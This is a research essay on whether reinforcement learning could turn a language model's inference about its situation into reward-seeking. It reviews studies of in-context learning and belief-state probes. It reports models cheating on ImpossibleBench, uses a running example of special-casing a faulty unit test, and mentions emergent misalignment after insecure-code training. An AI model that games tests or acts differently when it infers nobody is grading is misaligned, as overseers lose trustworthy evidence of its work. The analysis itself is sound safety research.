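# Can reinforcement learning redirect a language model's task inference toward reward?

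## What language models learn from text and what reinforcement learning changes

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next word, or word fragment, given the preceding text. Pretraining adjusts the network's numerical parameters, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large collection of human writing and code. This produces a pretrained model, or base model. In later reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, some process scores the attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring output more probable. Researchers disagree about how this later training changes the network beyond improving its scores.

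Identical text may call for different responses depending on where it came from. Suppose a model is asked to write a function `is_prime`, which should return true for prime numbers, and is given a file of tests. One test asserts that 7 is not prime, so no correct function can pass. If the text comes from a working repository, a programmer will probably notice the mistake next and correct the test or complain about it. If it is an automatically marked exercise, adding a line that returns false for 7 gets full marks. If someone planted the contradiction to find out whether the model cheats, the good answer is to stop and report it.

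In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of two established coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, and counted any pass as a cheat. On one set of problems, the prompt asked for a function that met the specification and forbade changes to the tests. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, cheated more than 85% of the time. When a longer prompt told the models to look for faulty tests and to stop and explain if they found one, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Simply obeying the longer prompt would produce the same drop, so the drop doesn't show that either model had worked out which kind of situation it was in. But the change in wording affected how the models handled contradictions without significantly affecting their performance on the original, solvable problems.

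### Predicting text and inferring its source

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the next token xᵢ given the preceding tokens, called the context. A token is a word or part of a word. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to lower its average loss. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. This objective, called next-token prediction, does not refer to authors, tasks or purposes.

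Training a language model to predict text encourages it to infer traits of the author. In a hypothetical collection of code, half the files come from careful programmers, whose next function has a bug 10% of the time, and half from careless ones, whose next function has a bug 50% of the time. A model that ignores the difference does best by predicting a 30% chance of a bug everywhere, with an average loss of 0.88 bits per function. A model that uses the earlier code to tell the groups apart reduces the loss to 0.73 bits. This reduction pushes training toward whatever features of the earlier code distinguish the two groups, even if nobody labels the files.

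Andreas tested this in a toy setting, an imagined encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes both sets. He trained a small network on 10,000 ten-sentence articles with no author labels. By the fifth token of an article, a linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set that state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of the propositions the network generated were A-type. So the network had inferred the type of author, and that inference steered what it wrote. Andreas stresses that real text is far messier. Language models of the time also often failed to write consistently as the intended speaker.

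*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that, on real training data, placing a document's web address before its text made the text easier to predict from the start of training. After 60 billion tokens, the resulting model performed as well across nine tasks as a standard model trained on 100 billion. Broad labels for topic or quality had no noticeable effect, though *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found gains from other kinds of label if they were fine-grained enough. Models seem to learn to infer the source of a text because ordinary pretraining mostly withholds such labels. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings from a family of artificial grammars, with or without a tag naming the grammar. Models trained without tags could infer the grammar from as few as five tokens, while models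 trained with detailed tags were near chance at that length and needed more text to catch up.

Task inference is the use of context to estimate which task, situation or author is producing the text. That unobserved source is called the latent task, and it need not be a person. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a model of the author alone would predict badly, because what people write depends heavily on their circumstances. Those circumstances include who will read the text and whether anyone will grade it.

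A model that predicts text well can therefore do a task badly. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub. They gave it three solved problems followed by a new one, and varied whether the solutions were correct or contained subtle bugs, such as a count that is off by one. After buggy examples, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding a comment that asked for correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. One explanation, which *Inverse Scaling* (2023) adopts, is that buggy code in the training data tends to precede more buggy code, so a model imitates the data better by continuing the pattern. Models can also reproduce a bug without inferring anything about the author. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found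 that code models favoured known bugs over their fixes even though the fixes were more common in the training data, perhaps because a model of programmers' code assigns a high probability to mistakes they often make.

In-context learning, which is any improvement at a task that comes from information in the prompt without changing the weights, uses the same mechanism. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt containing the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a base model from 2020, gave the highest probability to "Polish". An occupation would also have made sense after the last "was", but the earlier lines rule that out. On Xie and colleagues' account, the model uses the two examples to infer which of the many patterns from pretraining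 applies, rather than to learn a new skill, much as Andreas's network inferred which author was writing.

### What reinforcement learning does to the weights

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a function from what an agent observes to a probability distribution over its actions. A language model already fits this definition, with the context as the observation and the next token as the action, so reinforcement learning can start with the pretrained model as the policy. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. The model gets a prompt and writes until it is done, perhaps running programs along the way, and then a grader assigns the attempt a number, called the reward. The grader can be a test suite, a program that checks a final answer, or another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that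 made ChatGPT a success, the scores derive from people's judgements of the output. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, explains that this method is now one part of a larger training process.

In its simplest form the weight update after an episode is

Δθ = α · (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the prompt and y for everything the model wrote. π(y | x) is the probability the policy assigned to y, R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and α sets the size of the step. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, three pass the tests and earn 1, and five fail and earn 0. With the average reward of 3/8 as the baseline, R − b is 5/8 for each passing attempt, so the update pushes the model toward it, and −3/8 for each failing attempt, so the update pushes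 the model away from it. Practical algorithms refine this method but keep the same principle.

The update applies to the whole of y. Current models usually write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before the answer. Even when the grader looks only at the answer, the update strengthens the reasoning that preceded a success. If that reasoning included a guess about how the tests work, the guess becomes more likely too, as does a line of code that special-cases the number 7. The update strengthens a passing attempt in the same way whether the function was right or only fitted the tests.

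R appears in the formula as a multiplier that the training program applies from outside, after the model has finished writing. The model need not receive the number as input, and nothing in the procedure requires the network to represent reward or want it. Ringer, in *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*, disputes a familiar story in which a person gives a model reward for behavior they approve of, and the model learns to fool people, who are easily fooled, to get more. The questionable step is the claim that the model receives reward. On this view, reinforcement learning is more like breeding than paying wages, since it keeps and strengthens whatever tendencies happened to go with high scores. The update rule alone does not determine whether those tendencies include the pursuit of high scores.

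Information about reward can still reach the model by other routes. A coding agent usually runs the tests itself and reads the failures. In the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, the models could submit up to ten times and received a report on failed tests after each submission. A base model was also presumably trained on a good deal of text about exams, benchmarks and automatic marking.

### Networks that learn how to learn

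Meta-reinforcement learning, an older line of research, deliberately gives the network the reward as an input. It trains a single network on many related tasks, shows it the results of its earlier actions, and scores it on how well it does over a series of attempts at each new task. The network has no advance information about which action will be rewarded, so it can score well across the series only by identifying that action early and then using it. This training can build a procedure for learning from experience into the weights, and that procedure then runs in the network's activations while the weights stay fixed.

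Two groups showed this in 2016. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, a type that carries a memory from step to step. The network received its past actions and rewards along with each new observation. The researchers kept its memory between attempts at the same task and wiped it when the task changed. One family of tasks was the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The player has a limited number of pulls to divide between trying machines out and using the best one so far. With ten machines and 100 pulls, the trained network collected 83.5 points on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a mathematical method designed for such problems, and 49.9 for random play. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network collected only 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same network matched the index when the researchers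 trained it to copy the index's choices, so it could represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a similar network on 20,000 two-armed bandits with 100 pulls each, froze its weights and tested it on 300 new bandits. It outperformed two standard algorithms but did somewhat worse than the Gittins index. When they removed the input that carried the last reward, performance dropped to chance. A network that learns this way, with its weights frozen, can adapt to a new task only if some trace of the outcome enters its context. The ordinary update described above, by contrast, can improve a model over training even if the model never receives its reward as input.

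It is unclear how much these networks learned about learning. They did well on tasks like those they had trained on and much less well on others. Moeini and colleagues mention the hypothesis that the networks only identify which familiar task a new one resembles and act accordingly. This would be task inference, with rewards as part of the evidence. Agents since 2023 have done better on unfamiliar tasks, but Moeini and colleagues describe the reason as an open problem. In their survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) warn that without precise definitions and measures, it is hard to judge whether the abilities that emerge in large general-purpose models are genuine meta-learning.

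### Three possible products of training

Suppose the model facing the faulty prime test has trained on thousands of exercises graded only by a test suite. Special-casing an awkward test earned reward, so the updates made this behavior more likely, and the finished model does it routinely. Quite different mechanisms in the network could explain this.

Special-casing may be a trained habit, in which a failing test triggers a special case even when the context shows that writing one will no longer be rewarded. The model would then write the special case even if the prompt stated that an engineer will read the code and reject any such line.

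The model may instead be reward-seeking, meaning that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its actions, whether reward is its final aim or a means to something else. This would not require a new way of learning. The pretrained model could already use clues in a text to tell a tutorial from an exam, and reinforcement learning might put that same ability to work on finding and obtaining reward. We call this change redirection. If this model is told about the engineer, it drops the special case because its best guess about what scores well has changed.

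A test of whether training has taught a model to learn from its scores should use an arbitrary reward rule, so that general knowledge about graders doesn't help. For example, the rule could give a bonus to functions with an even number of lines, and the model would see only its score after each attempt. If training has taught the model to learn this way, it should find the rule faster than its own base model does with the same record of attempts and scores in the context. Improvement across attempts is not enough to show that training added anything, because in-context learning already gives base models some of this ability.

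One model could well contain a mixture, with habits in the contexts it practised most and something more flexible elsewhere. All of these produce the same special case on the training exercises and earn the same reward, so developers cannot distinguish them by training scores. After training, a habit should stay close to the contexts that formed it, and developers who find those contexts can train against it. Reward-seeking would carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and good conduct in a test would then be weak evidence about conduct where the model infers that nobody is scoring, or that the scorer wants something else. A learned learner could pick up a new way to exploit a grader after release, with its weights frozen, wherever its scores appear in its context. Whether reinforcement learning redirects task inference toward reward therefore depends on how general the resulting objective is and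 whether training built anything that the pretrained model lacked. Both questions need evidence from outside the training tasks.

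## Evidence that pretrained models infer what is producing the text

Reinforcement learning can redirect task inference only if the pretrained model already infers tasks. Sensitivity to context is weak evidence that it does, since a model that only copied nearby wording would also change its output when the prompt changed. Researchers have therefore tried to define precisely what it would mean for a model to infer what is producing the text. They have then looked for this inference in small networks trained on data they designed and in large language models.

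### Averaging over latent concepts

Xie and colleagues write the model's prediction as an average:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over latent concepts, which are hidden variables that fix the statistics of a document. One example is a style of biography that gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The first factor is how probable the output would be if the text came from that concept. The second is how probable the concept is given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this depends on how common the concept is and how probable the prompt is under it.

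Suppose the coding model is given a test that wrongly asserts 7 is not prime, and the context makes a working repository 70% probable, an automatically marked exercise 20% and a planted contradiction 10%. Suppose also that a special case for 7 would come next 5% of the time in the repository, 60% in the exercise and 2% in the planted contradiction. The predicted probability of a special case is then 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 16%. If a comment mentioning an autograder changes the first three probabilities to 15%, 80% and 5%, the prediction rises to about 49%, even though the probability of a special case within each kind of text is unchanged.

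Examples in a prompt change the second factor. In the prompt about Einstein, Gandhi and Curie, suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 10% to "name, then nationality" and 90% to "name, then occupation", and each example is four times as probable under the nationality concept as under the occupation concept. The probability of the nationality concept then rises to 31% after one example, 64% after two and 99% after five.

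But a list of examples is an odd document. Biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between examples are improbable under every concept, and they may happen to be less improbable under the wrong one. If each join favored the occupation concept by a factor of three, an example would still be net evidence for nationality, by 4/3. If the factor were five, more examples would push the model toward the wrong answer. Xie and colleagues prove that the model settles on the right concept if, for every rival concept θ,

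Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Here θ* is the concept behind the prompt, and j runs over the tokens of one example. KLⱼ, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that token j gives for θ* over another concept θ. The terms on the right bound the misleading evidence from the unnatural start of each example and from the separator between examples. When the inequality holds for every other concept, their weights shrink exponentially as the number of examples grows, and the prediction approaches the best one possible. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because the text is unnatural only where examples join. Both the questions and the answers in a prompt therefore provide evidence about the task. A concept that fails the condition must be very similar to θ*, so confusing the two reduces accuracy only slightly.

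The proof assumes that the model has fitted its pretraining data perfectly, that the prompt contains unlimited examples and that the prompt's concept appeared in pretraining. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) drops the first two assumptions and shows that the number of examples an imperfectly trained model needs grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. Its proof still requires the task to make up some minimum share of the pretraining data, since a model could hardly recognise a task that was almost absent from that data.

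To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC, with 1,000 documents (about 10 million tokens) generated from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a source that moves between unobserved states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each step. They trained small networks on the documents and then gave them prompts of up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. In one setting, with 64 examples of ten tokens each, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, got 60% of answers right with four layers and 85% with sixteen. An older recurrent design reached 96%.

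When Xie and colleagues trained a transformer on documents from a single concept, adding examples to the prompt no longer helped. In-context learning also failed after training on random transitions, even though that data contained every possible pair of adjacent tokens. The network apparently learned to use examples only because its training documents came from several sources that it had to tell apart. Even with such training, in-context learning failed on prompts from five concepts that were absent from the training data.

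### Tokens that stand for a task

Nobody has a list of the concepts behind real text. In *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tried to recover a few of them from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 base model with under a billion parameters. For each of eight classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews or detecting hate speech, they added ten new tokens to the model's vocabulary. They trained the vectors for these tokens to make the right label more probable when the tokens came before an input. They froze the rest of the model, so whatever the tokens achieve must come from abilities it already had.

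They then computed how strongly each of 100 labelled examples led the model to predict the task's learned tokens, and put the top four examples into a prompt. If the tokens represent the task, the model should infer the task most easily from these examples. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, the chosen examples gave a 12.5% relative improvement in accuracy over randomly chosen ones. There was no improvement when they used random words instead of the learned tokens to choose the examples. On 200 school mathematics problems, examples chosen with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model raised ChatGPT's score from 76.5% to 81.2%.

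The examples GPT-2 chose also helped much larger models, so the learned tokens probably capture something about the tasks and not only quirks of GPT-2. But the experiment doesn't measure what the larger models inferred. The chosen film reviews were longer and more complex than the rejected ones, and the chosen mathematics solutions had more step-by-step deduction. The chosen examples may have helped because they were better, whether or not the models inferred a latent concept.

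### Reading the estimate from a network's activations

A more direct test compares a network's internal activity with an ideal observer's estimate, so it doesn't rely on a model's description of its situation. The test requires a source simple enough that researchers can calculate the ideal estimate exactly.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a source that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who knows this rule but joins at an unknown point has to infer the position in the cycle. The observer's probabilities over the source's hidden states, which here are the positions in the cycle, are called a belief state. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After 1 and then 0, there are two equally likely positions, one always followed by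 0 and the other always followed by 1. In both cases the observer gives 0 a 50% chance of coming next, but the belief states differ and lead to different predictions further ahead.

The exact rule for updating a belief state η, written as a row of probabilities, after token x is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another, **1** is a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

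Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the output of a source with three hidden states and three tokens, without showing it the states. An observer who knows how the source works can use the tokens so far to assign a probability to each hidden state. These probabilities are called a belief state, and the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The researchers fitted a linear map, called a linear probe, from the network's activations (64 numbers at each token) to the correct belief state. The probe reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004, which is a typical error of roughly 0.02 in each probability. A probe fitted to a fifth of the data did about as well on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of belief states and inputs, the probe could do no better than map everything to the center of the triangle, so the fractal was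 not an artifact of fitting.

With this source, however, beliefs and next-token predictions carry much the same information, so the network could have been representing only its predictions. A second source emits two random bits and then a third bit computed from them. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network distinguished histories that led to the same next-token prediction. The match with belief states appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all layers.

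Each of these tiny networks was trained on a single source, so it had to infer the source's state but not which source produced its input. Shai and colleagues also note that they did not test whether the network carries out Bayesian updating. They found an estimate of the source's state in the activations but did not show that the network uses it.

Two papers from 2026 use settings closer to real language models. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) hid a variable in ordinary-looking English. While a 2-billion-parameter model wrote short documents, Jerpelea added one of eight fixed vectors to its activations at every token, which slightly biased its choice of words. The active vector stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then switched to one of its two neighbors on a ring. A smaller model was trained from scratch on 400,000 of these documents, without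 access to the vectors. A probe of its activations matched the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the active vector at 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for the ideal observer.

A comparison model, trained on text in which the active vector could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising how each vector affects the wording. Knowing how the hidden variable moves seems to account for only the remaining 0.08. So in more natural text, the model only partly tracked the hidden variable.

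*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly released models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, without training them further. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The language models therefore had to work out the rules of an unfamiliar source and track its current state. Their predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Late in the string, linear probes recovered the correct belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the source.

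Balcells and colleagues also changed the part of the activations that the probe had identified. The model's predictions were about as accurate as those of the unmodified model when the researchers wrote in the appropriate belief state, but much worse when they wrote in an unrelated one. This indicates that the models use the estimate when they predict, which is some of the evidence the 2024 experiment lacked.

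The researchers had selected sources that the models predicted well, so the results can't show how often language models do this. For most sources, Qwen3.5-9B, the model used for the main results, predicted about as accurately as a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. The probe results suggest that its activations held information about the source that its output didn't fully use. The smallest Gemma model often did no better than a predictor that uses only the last letter.

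### Inference without working through Bayes' rule

A network can make Bayesian predictions without storing a list of possible sources or applying Bayes' rule to it. Imagine training a network to predict flips of many different coins, whose chances of landing heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The textbook method considers every possible bias, weights each one by how well it explains the flips so far, and averages their predictions. For these coins the whole calculation reduces to

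p(heads next) = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After three heads and a tail, the predicted probability of heads on the next flip is 4/6. A network that learns to count heads and flips and combine the counts in this way makes the same predictions as the textbook method without representing any of the coin's possible biases.

This is called amortised inference. Most of the computation needed to find out how evidence should change predictions happens during training, over a very large number of examples, and the trained model can then go quickly from context to answer. The formula of Xie and colleagues describes the predictions that a good model should make, but the steps inside the network may look nothing like it. A model that reads a file with a failing test may have learned that certain features of the file go with certain continuations, so it need not consider repositories, exercises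 and planted contradictions one by one.

Training shapes this function only on the kinds of context in the training data. The shortcut may be close to the exact calculation on familiar text, but on unusual text it may give answers that no consistent set of beliefs would produce.

### Tests of Bayesian consistency

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) looks for this kind of inconsistency on exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. A Bayesian who regards data as exchangeable must satisfy the martingale property, which says that simulating further data from the current prediction can't change that prediction on average. After three heads and a tail, for example, the coin formula gives 4/6 for heads. A simulated next flip comes up heads with probability 4/6, which moves the prediction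 to 5/7, or tails with probability 2/6, which moves it to 4/7. The average weighted by those probabilities is still 4/6, because a flip simulated from the prediction adds no new information.

Falck and colleagues gave six models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, records of 50 coin flips and had them generate more. They compared the results with the range a true Bayesian would produce. Most models stayed within the range for 25 further flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but the models left it more often when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on records of imaginary patients written in words. Some models' uncertainty also shrank too slowly as the data grew. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

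Falck and colleagues raise a fairly mild explanation for the failures over long sequences. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it will do so in about 22% of 25-step sequences and 63% of 100-step sequences. The test also assumes that a model should treat coin flips as exchangeable, but a real document that begins with a list of flips may turn into something else. A model that allows for this won't treat the flips as exchangeable, so it can fail the test even if its inferences are consistent over a wider range of sources. The theory of Xie and colleagues doesn't treat the examples in a prompt as exchangeable either.

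This defense is limited. In GINC, where Xie and colleagues designed the sources themselves, reordering the same four examples changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%. The examples were independent draws from one concept, so their order should have had little effect on an ideal learner's predictions.

These failures rule out exact Bayesian updating on repeated independent data, at least in the models tested, which date from 2023 or earlier. They are compatible with a rough estimate of what kind of text the model is reading, which is all that redirection needs. But they are a reason to distrust the model's confidence in that estimate, particularly after it has written a long passage of its own. Falck and colleagues suggest looking for the same drift in chains of thought, where a model treats its earlier guesses as context for later ones.

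### Recognising a task and learning one

Wies and colleagues conclude from their proof that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning one. They cite experiments in which replacing the labels in a prompt's examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy. If film reviews with random "positive" and "negative" labels still help, they must be helping the model identify the task as sentiment classification, which it can already do. Wang and colleagues found in their own tests that the claim about random labels was not entirely accurate, so correct labels do seem to contribute something.

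*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the examples and applies what it learned about that task in pretraining. In task learning, it picks up a mapping from inputs to labels that pretraining did not contain. For instance, if a prompt labels favorable reviews "7" and unfavorable ones "3", knowing about sentiment is not enough, and the model has to learn from the examples which number stands for which sentiment.

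Pan and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on a wide range of classification datasets. Recognition alone gave useful accuracy, but it did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning emerged as models grew, and then improved steadily with more examples. So recognition can't fully explain what large models do with a prompt. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning is worse where the competition is stronger.

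The evidence for recognition is strong because it comes from methods with different weaknesses, including proofs, experiments with random labels and probes of activations. The evidence on new tasks is more mixed. The small transformer trained on GINC failed on prompts from unseen concepts. The much larger models that Balcells and colleagues studied learned to predict sources, most of which were unlikely to be in their training data. However, these models needed thousands of letters to do so, and the sources had only a few hidden states.

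A base model should therefore recognise an automatically marked exercise much more easily than it could discover an arbitrary rule, such as the bonus for an even number of lines. Its training data probably contained many such exercises, but it would have to learn the arbitrary rule from the scores, and none of these experiments put scores in the context.

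## The argument that this inference can be redirected toward reward

A base model that recognises an automatically marked exercise has probably also learned something about what earns marks in one. The argument for redirection starts from this knowledge.

An early informal version of the argument appeared on an online forum, in answer to a question about what would go wrong if someone trained an agent by pressing a reward button whenever it made them smile. The respondent pointed out that a pretrained model doesn't need trial and error to discover that pressing the button gets more reward than doing what people want, since even GPT-3 would give that answer if prompted. On this account, the model uses its surroundings and its own past actions to assign some probability to being in the "make humans smile" task. It then predicts the next part of a text about that task, which happens to be an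 action aimed at the button. The action earns reward, so the training update makes it more likely.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. A base model uses its context to estimate which situation or author is producing the text.
2. Some of the situations it can tell apart differ in how the output will be scored, and its training text contains information about what scores well in each.
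3. Early in reinforcement learning, the model's attempts come from its existing predictions, so some of them depend on a guess about scoring.
4. Attempts that act on a correct guess earn more reward on average than attempts that ignore scoring.
5. The weight update strengthens whatever computation led to the high-scoring attempts, including the guess and the step from the guess to the action.
6. Across many tasks with different graders, strengthening that general step raises reward more readily than forming a separate habit for each grader.

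If all six hold, training redirects the model's task inference toward reward.

The experiments on small networks and language models support premise 1, and premise 3 follows from how reinforcement learning generates its data. Premise 4 depends on the graders, because if honest work on the stated task always scored best, a model could not raise its score by guessing how it is graded. Premise 6 is the most disputed, and it depends on which kinds of solution training favors.

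Premise 3 answers a well-known objection. *Reward is not the optimization target* imagines an AI whose thoughts about collecting trash have been reinforced, and which knows that pressing a certain button would reinforce whatever it had just been thinking. The AI has no reason to press the button, because training has never reinforced thoughts about obtaining reinforcement. This is persuasive for an agent that starts without pretraining and would have to discover the button by chance, but a pretrained model can produce the relevant thought from the start of reinforcement learning. If it does so in 8% of its attempts, there is a 49% chance that a batch of eight contains at least one such attempt, which the update can then act on. If the probability were one in a million, a batch would almost never contain one.

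Another forum participant replied that a model can know how to get reward without being motivated to seek it. People know that their brains have a reward system, but most of them don't care much about stimulating it. That seems right, so the argument depends on how training changes the model's use of that knowledge. After a rewarded attempt at the button, training may have strengthened a tendency to press buttons in rooms like this one or a tendency to do whatever the model expects to be rewarded, and the reward for that attempt is the same in both cases.

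### Three routes from inference to action

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of latent characteristics, such as values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. The speaker may write formally at work and casually with friends, so it takes both the persona and the situation to predict behavior. The hidden concept in the formula of Xie and colleagues can be split in the same way:

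P(action | clue) = Σₛ P(s | clue) · Σₖ P(k | s) · P(action | s, k)

Here s is the situation and k is the kind of author. Reinforcement learning could change the result by three routes:

- (a) It could shift the prior over situations, so that the model more readily assumes it faces a graded exercise.
- (b) It could raise the weight of a kind of author that the model already represents, namely one who plays for the score.
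- (c) It could leave the model's estimate of the situation alone and change which action follows from it. In the purest case the model stops averaging over what authors would do and picks the action a with the highest expected reward, Σₛ P(s | clue) · R(a, s).

The test that wrongly asserts 7 is not prime can show how much these routes differ. Suppose the model notices a file called `grade.py`. The numbers below are invented.

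| | Real repository | Graded exercise | Honesty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the clue in this situation | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Posterior probability, given the clue | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| How often authors special-case the test | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Reward for honest work | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Reward for special-casing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives 0.06, 0.18 and 0.03, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.27, gives the posterior. If a model imitates the people who wrote its training text, it special-cases with probability 0.22 × 0.02 + 0.67 × 0.10 + 0.11 × 0.05, or 7.7%.

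#### A shifted prior

If training changes the priors to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the posterior probability of a graded exercise rises to 0.86, but the model special-cases only 9.1% of the time. Even if that probability were 1, the rate would be just 10%, because authors special-case in 10% of graded exercises. Route (a) alone therefore can't turn a predictor into a reward maximiser, since a model that changes only its beliefs about the situation still does what people usually do there.

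*From Words to Actions* (2024) reaches a similar result for language models that plan on behalf of an agent. In an idealised setting, the model's plan is an average over the policies of the experts in its training data, weighted by how probable each latent task is given the prompt. The paper calls this Bayesian aggregated imitation learning. Its full planning algorithm combines the model's recommendations with a separate exploration strategy, which imitation doesn't supply.

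#### A favored author

Suppose the 10% rate in graded exercises comes from one author in ten who tries to maximize the score and always special-cases there, while the other nine never do. This author knows which situation they are in, so they work honestly in the repository and the honesty test, where honesty scores better. If training shifted all the probability to this kind of author, the model would special-case whenever it imitated them in a graded exercise, which is 67% of the time. It would still be predicting text, and the probabilities it assigns to each situation would not change.

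The forum answer's author also anticipated this route, guessing that a model trained first on text and then on reward would mostly learn which people to imitate. The model's behavior in new settings would then depend more on those people than on the details of the training setup.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the idea for AI assistants. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, each training example is evidence about that character. To predict the effect of training a model to respond to an input x with an output y, they ask what sort of character would respond that way.

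This explains why a model that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Someone who slips security holes into code is more likely than average to be malicious, so the training made the model give more weight to malicious characters. The same training doesn't produce broad misalignment if the request explicitly asks for insecure code. According to Marks and colleagues, this is because writing insecure code is then evidence only of following instructions. Another possible explanation is that the model learns to write insecure code only in response to such requests, but that doesn't explain why the model in the first experiment talked about taking over the world.

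Studies of the models' activations support the same conclusion. Marks and colleagues describe a feature in GPT-4o that controls this kind of misalignment and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Lu and colleagues found a direction in activation space that separates the Assistant from other characters and also exists in the corresponding base models. But Marks and colleagues warn that some representations in trained models are new. Researchers may also find representations reused from pretraining more easily because they are easier to interpret, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

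This evidence makes route (b) plausible by showing that narrow training can bring out a whole character. But none of it is about an author who tries to get a high score, and the insecure-code experiments trained models on fixed examples rather than on reward. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure whether all of an assistant's goal-directed behavior comes from the character. In the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*, a commenter said it was especially important to know whether models remain like characters as reinforcement learning grows, since it may come to use more computing power than pretraining.

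#### A changed action

A maximiser starts with the same posterior as the untrained model. Honest work has an expected reward of 0.22 × 0.5 + 0.67 × 0.2 + 0.11 × 1, or 0.36, and special-casing has an expected reward of 0.62. The maximiser therefore special-cases 100% of the time instead of 7.7%, and the whole difference comes from how it uses that posterior.

Changing the stakes distinguishes route (b) from route (c). If special-casing in the honesty test loses 5 points instead of earning 0, its expected reward falls to 0.07, and the maximiser switches to honest work. The model that imitates well-informed score-players still special-cases 67% of the time, because the best action within each situation is the same as before. This comparison isn't decisive in practice, because the model might imitate an author who is as unsure of the situation as it is, and a sensible author in that position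 would also take the penalty into account.

*R²A* (2026) draws a related distinction between selecting a persona that fits the context and acting as that persona. Such distinctions need not correspond to separate parts of a network. Training could change the model's guess about the situation, the author it favors and the action it takes at the same time, and the same weights could contribute to all three.

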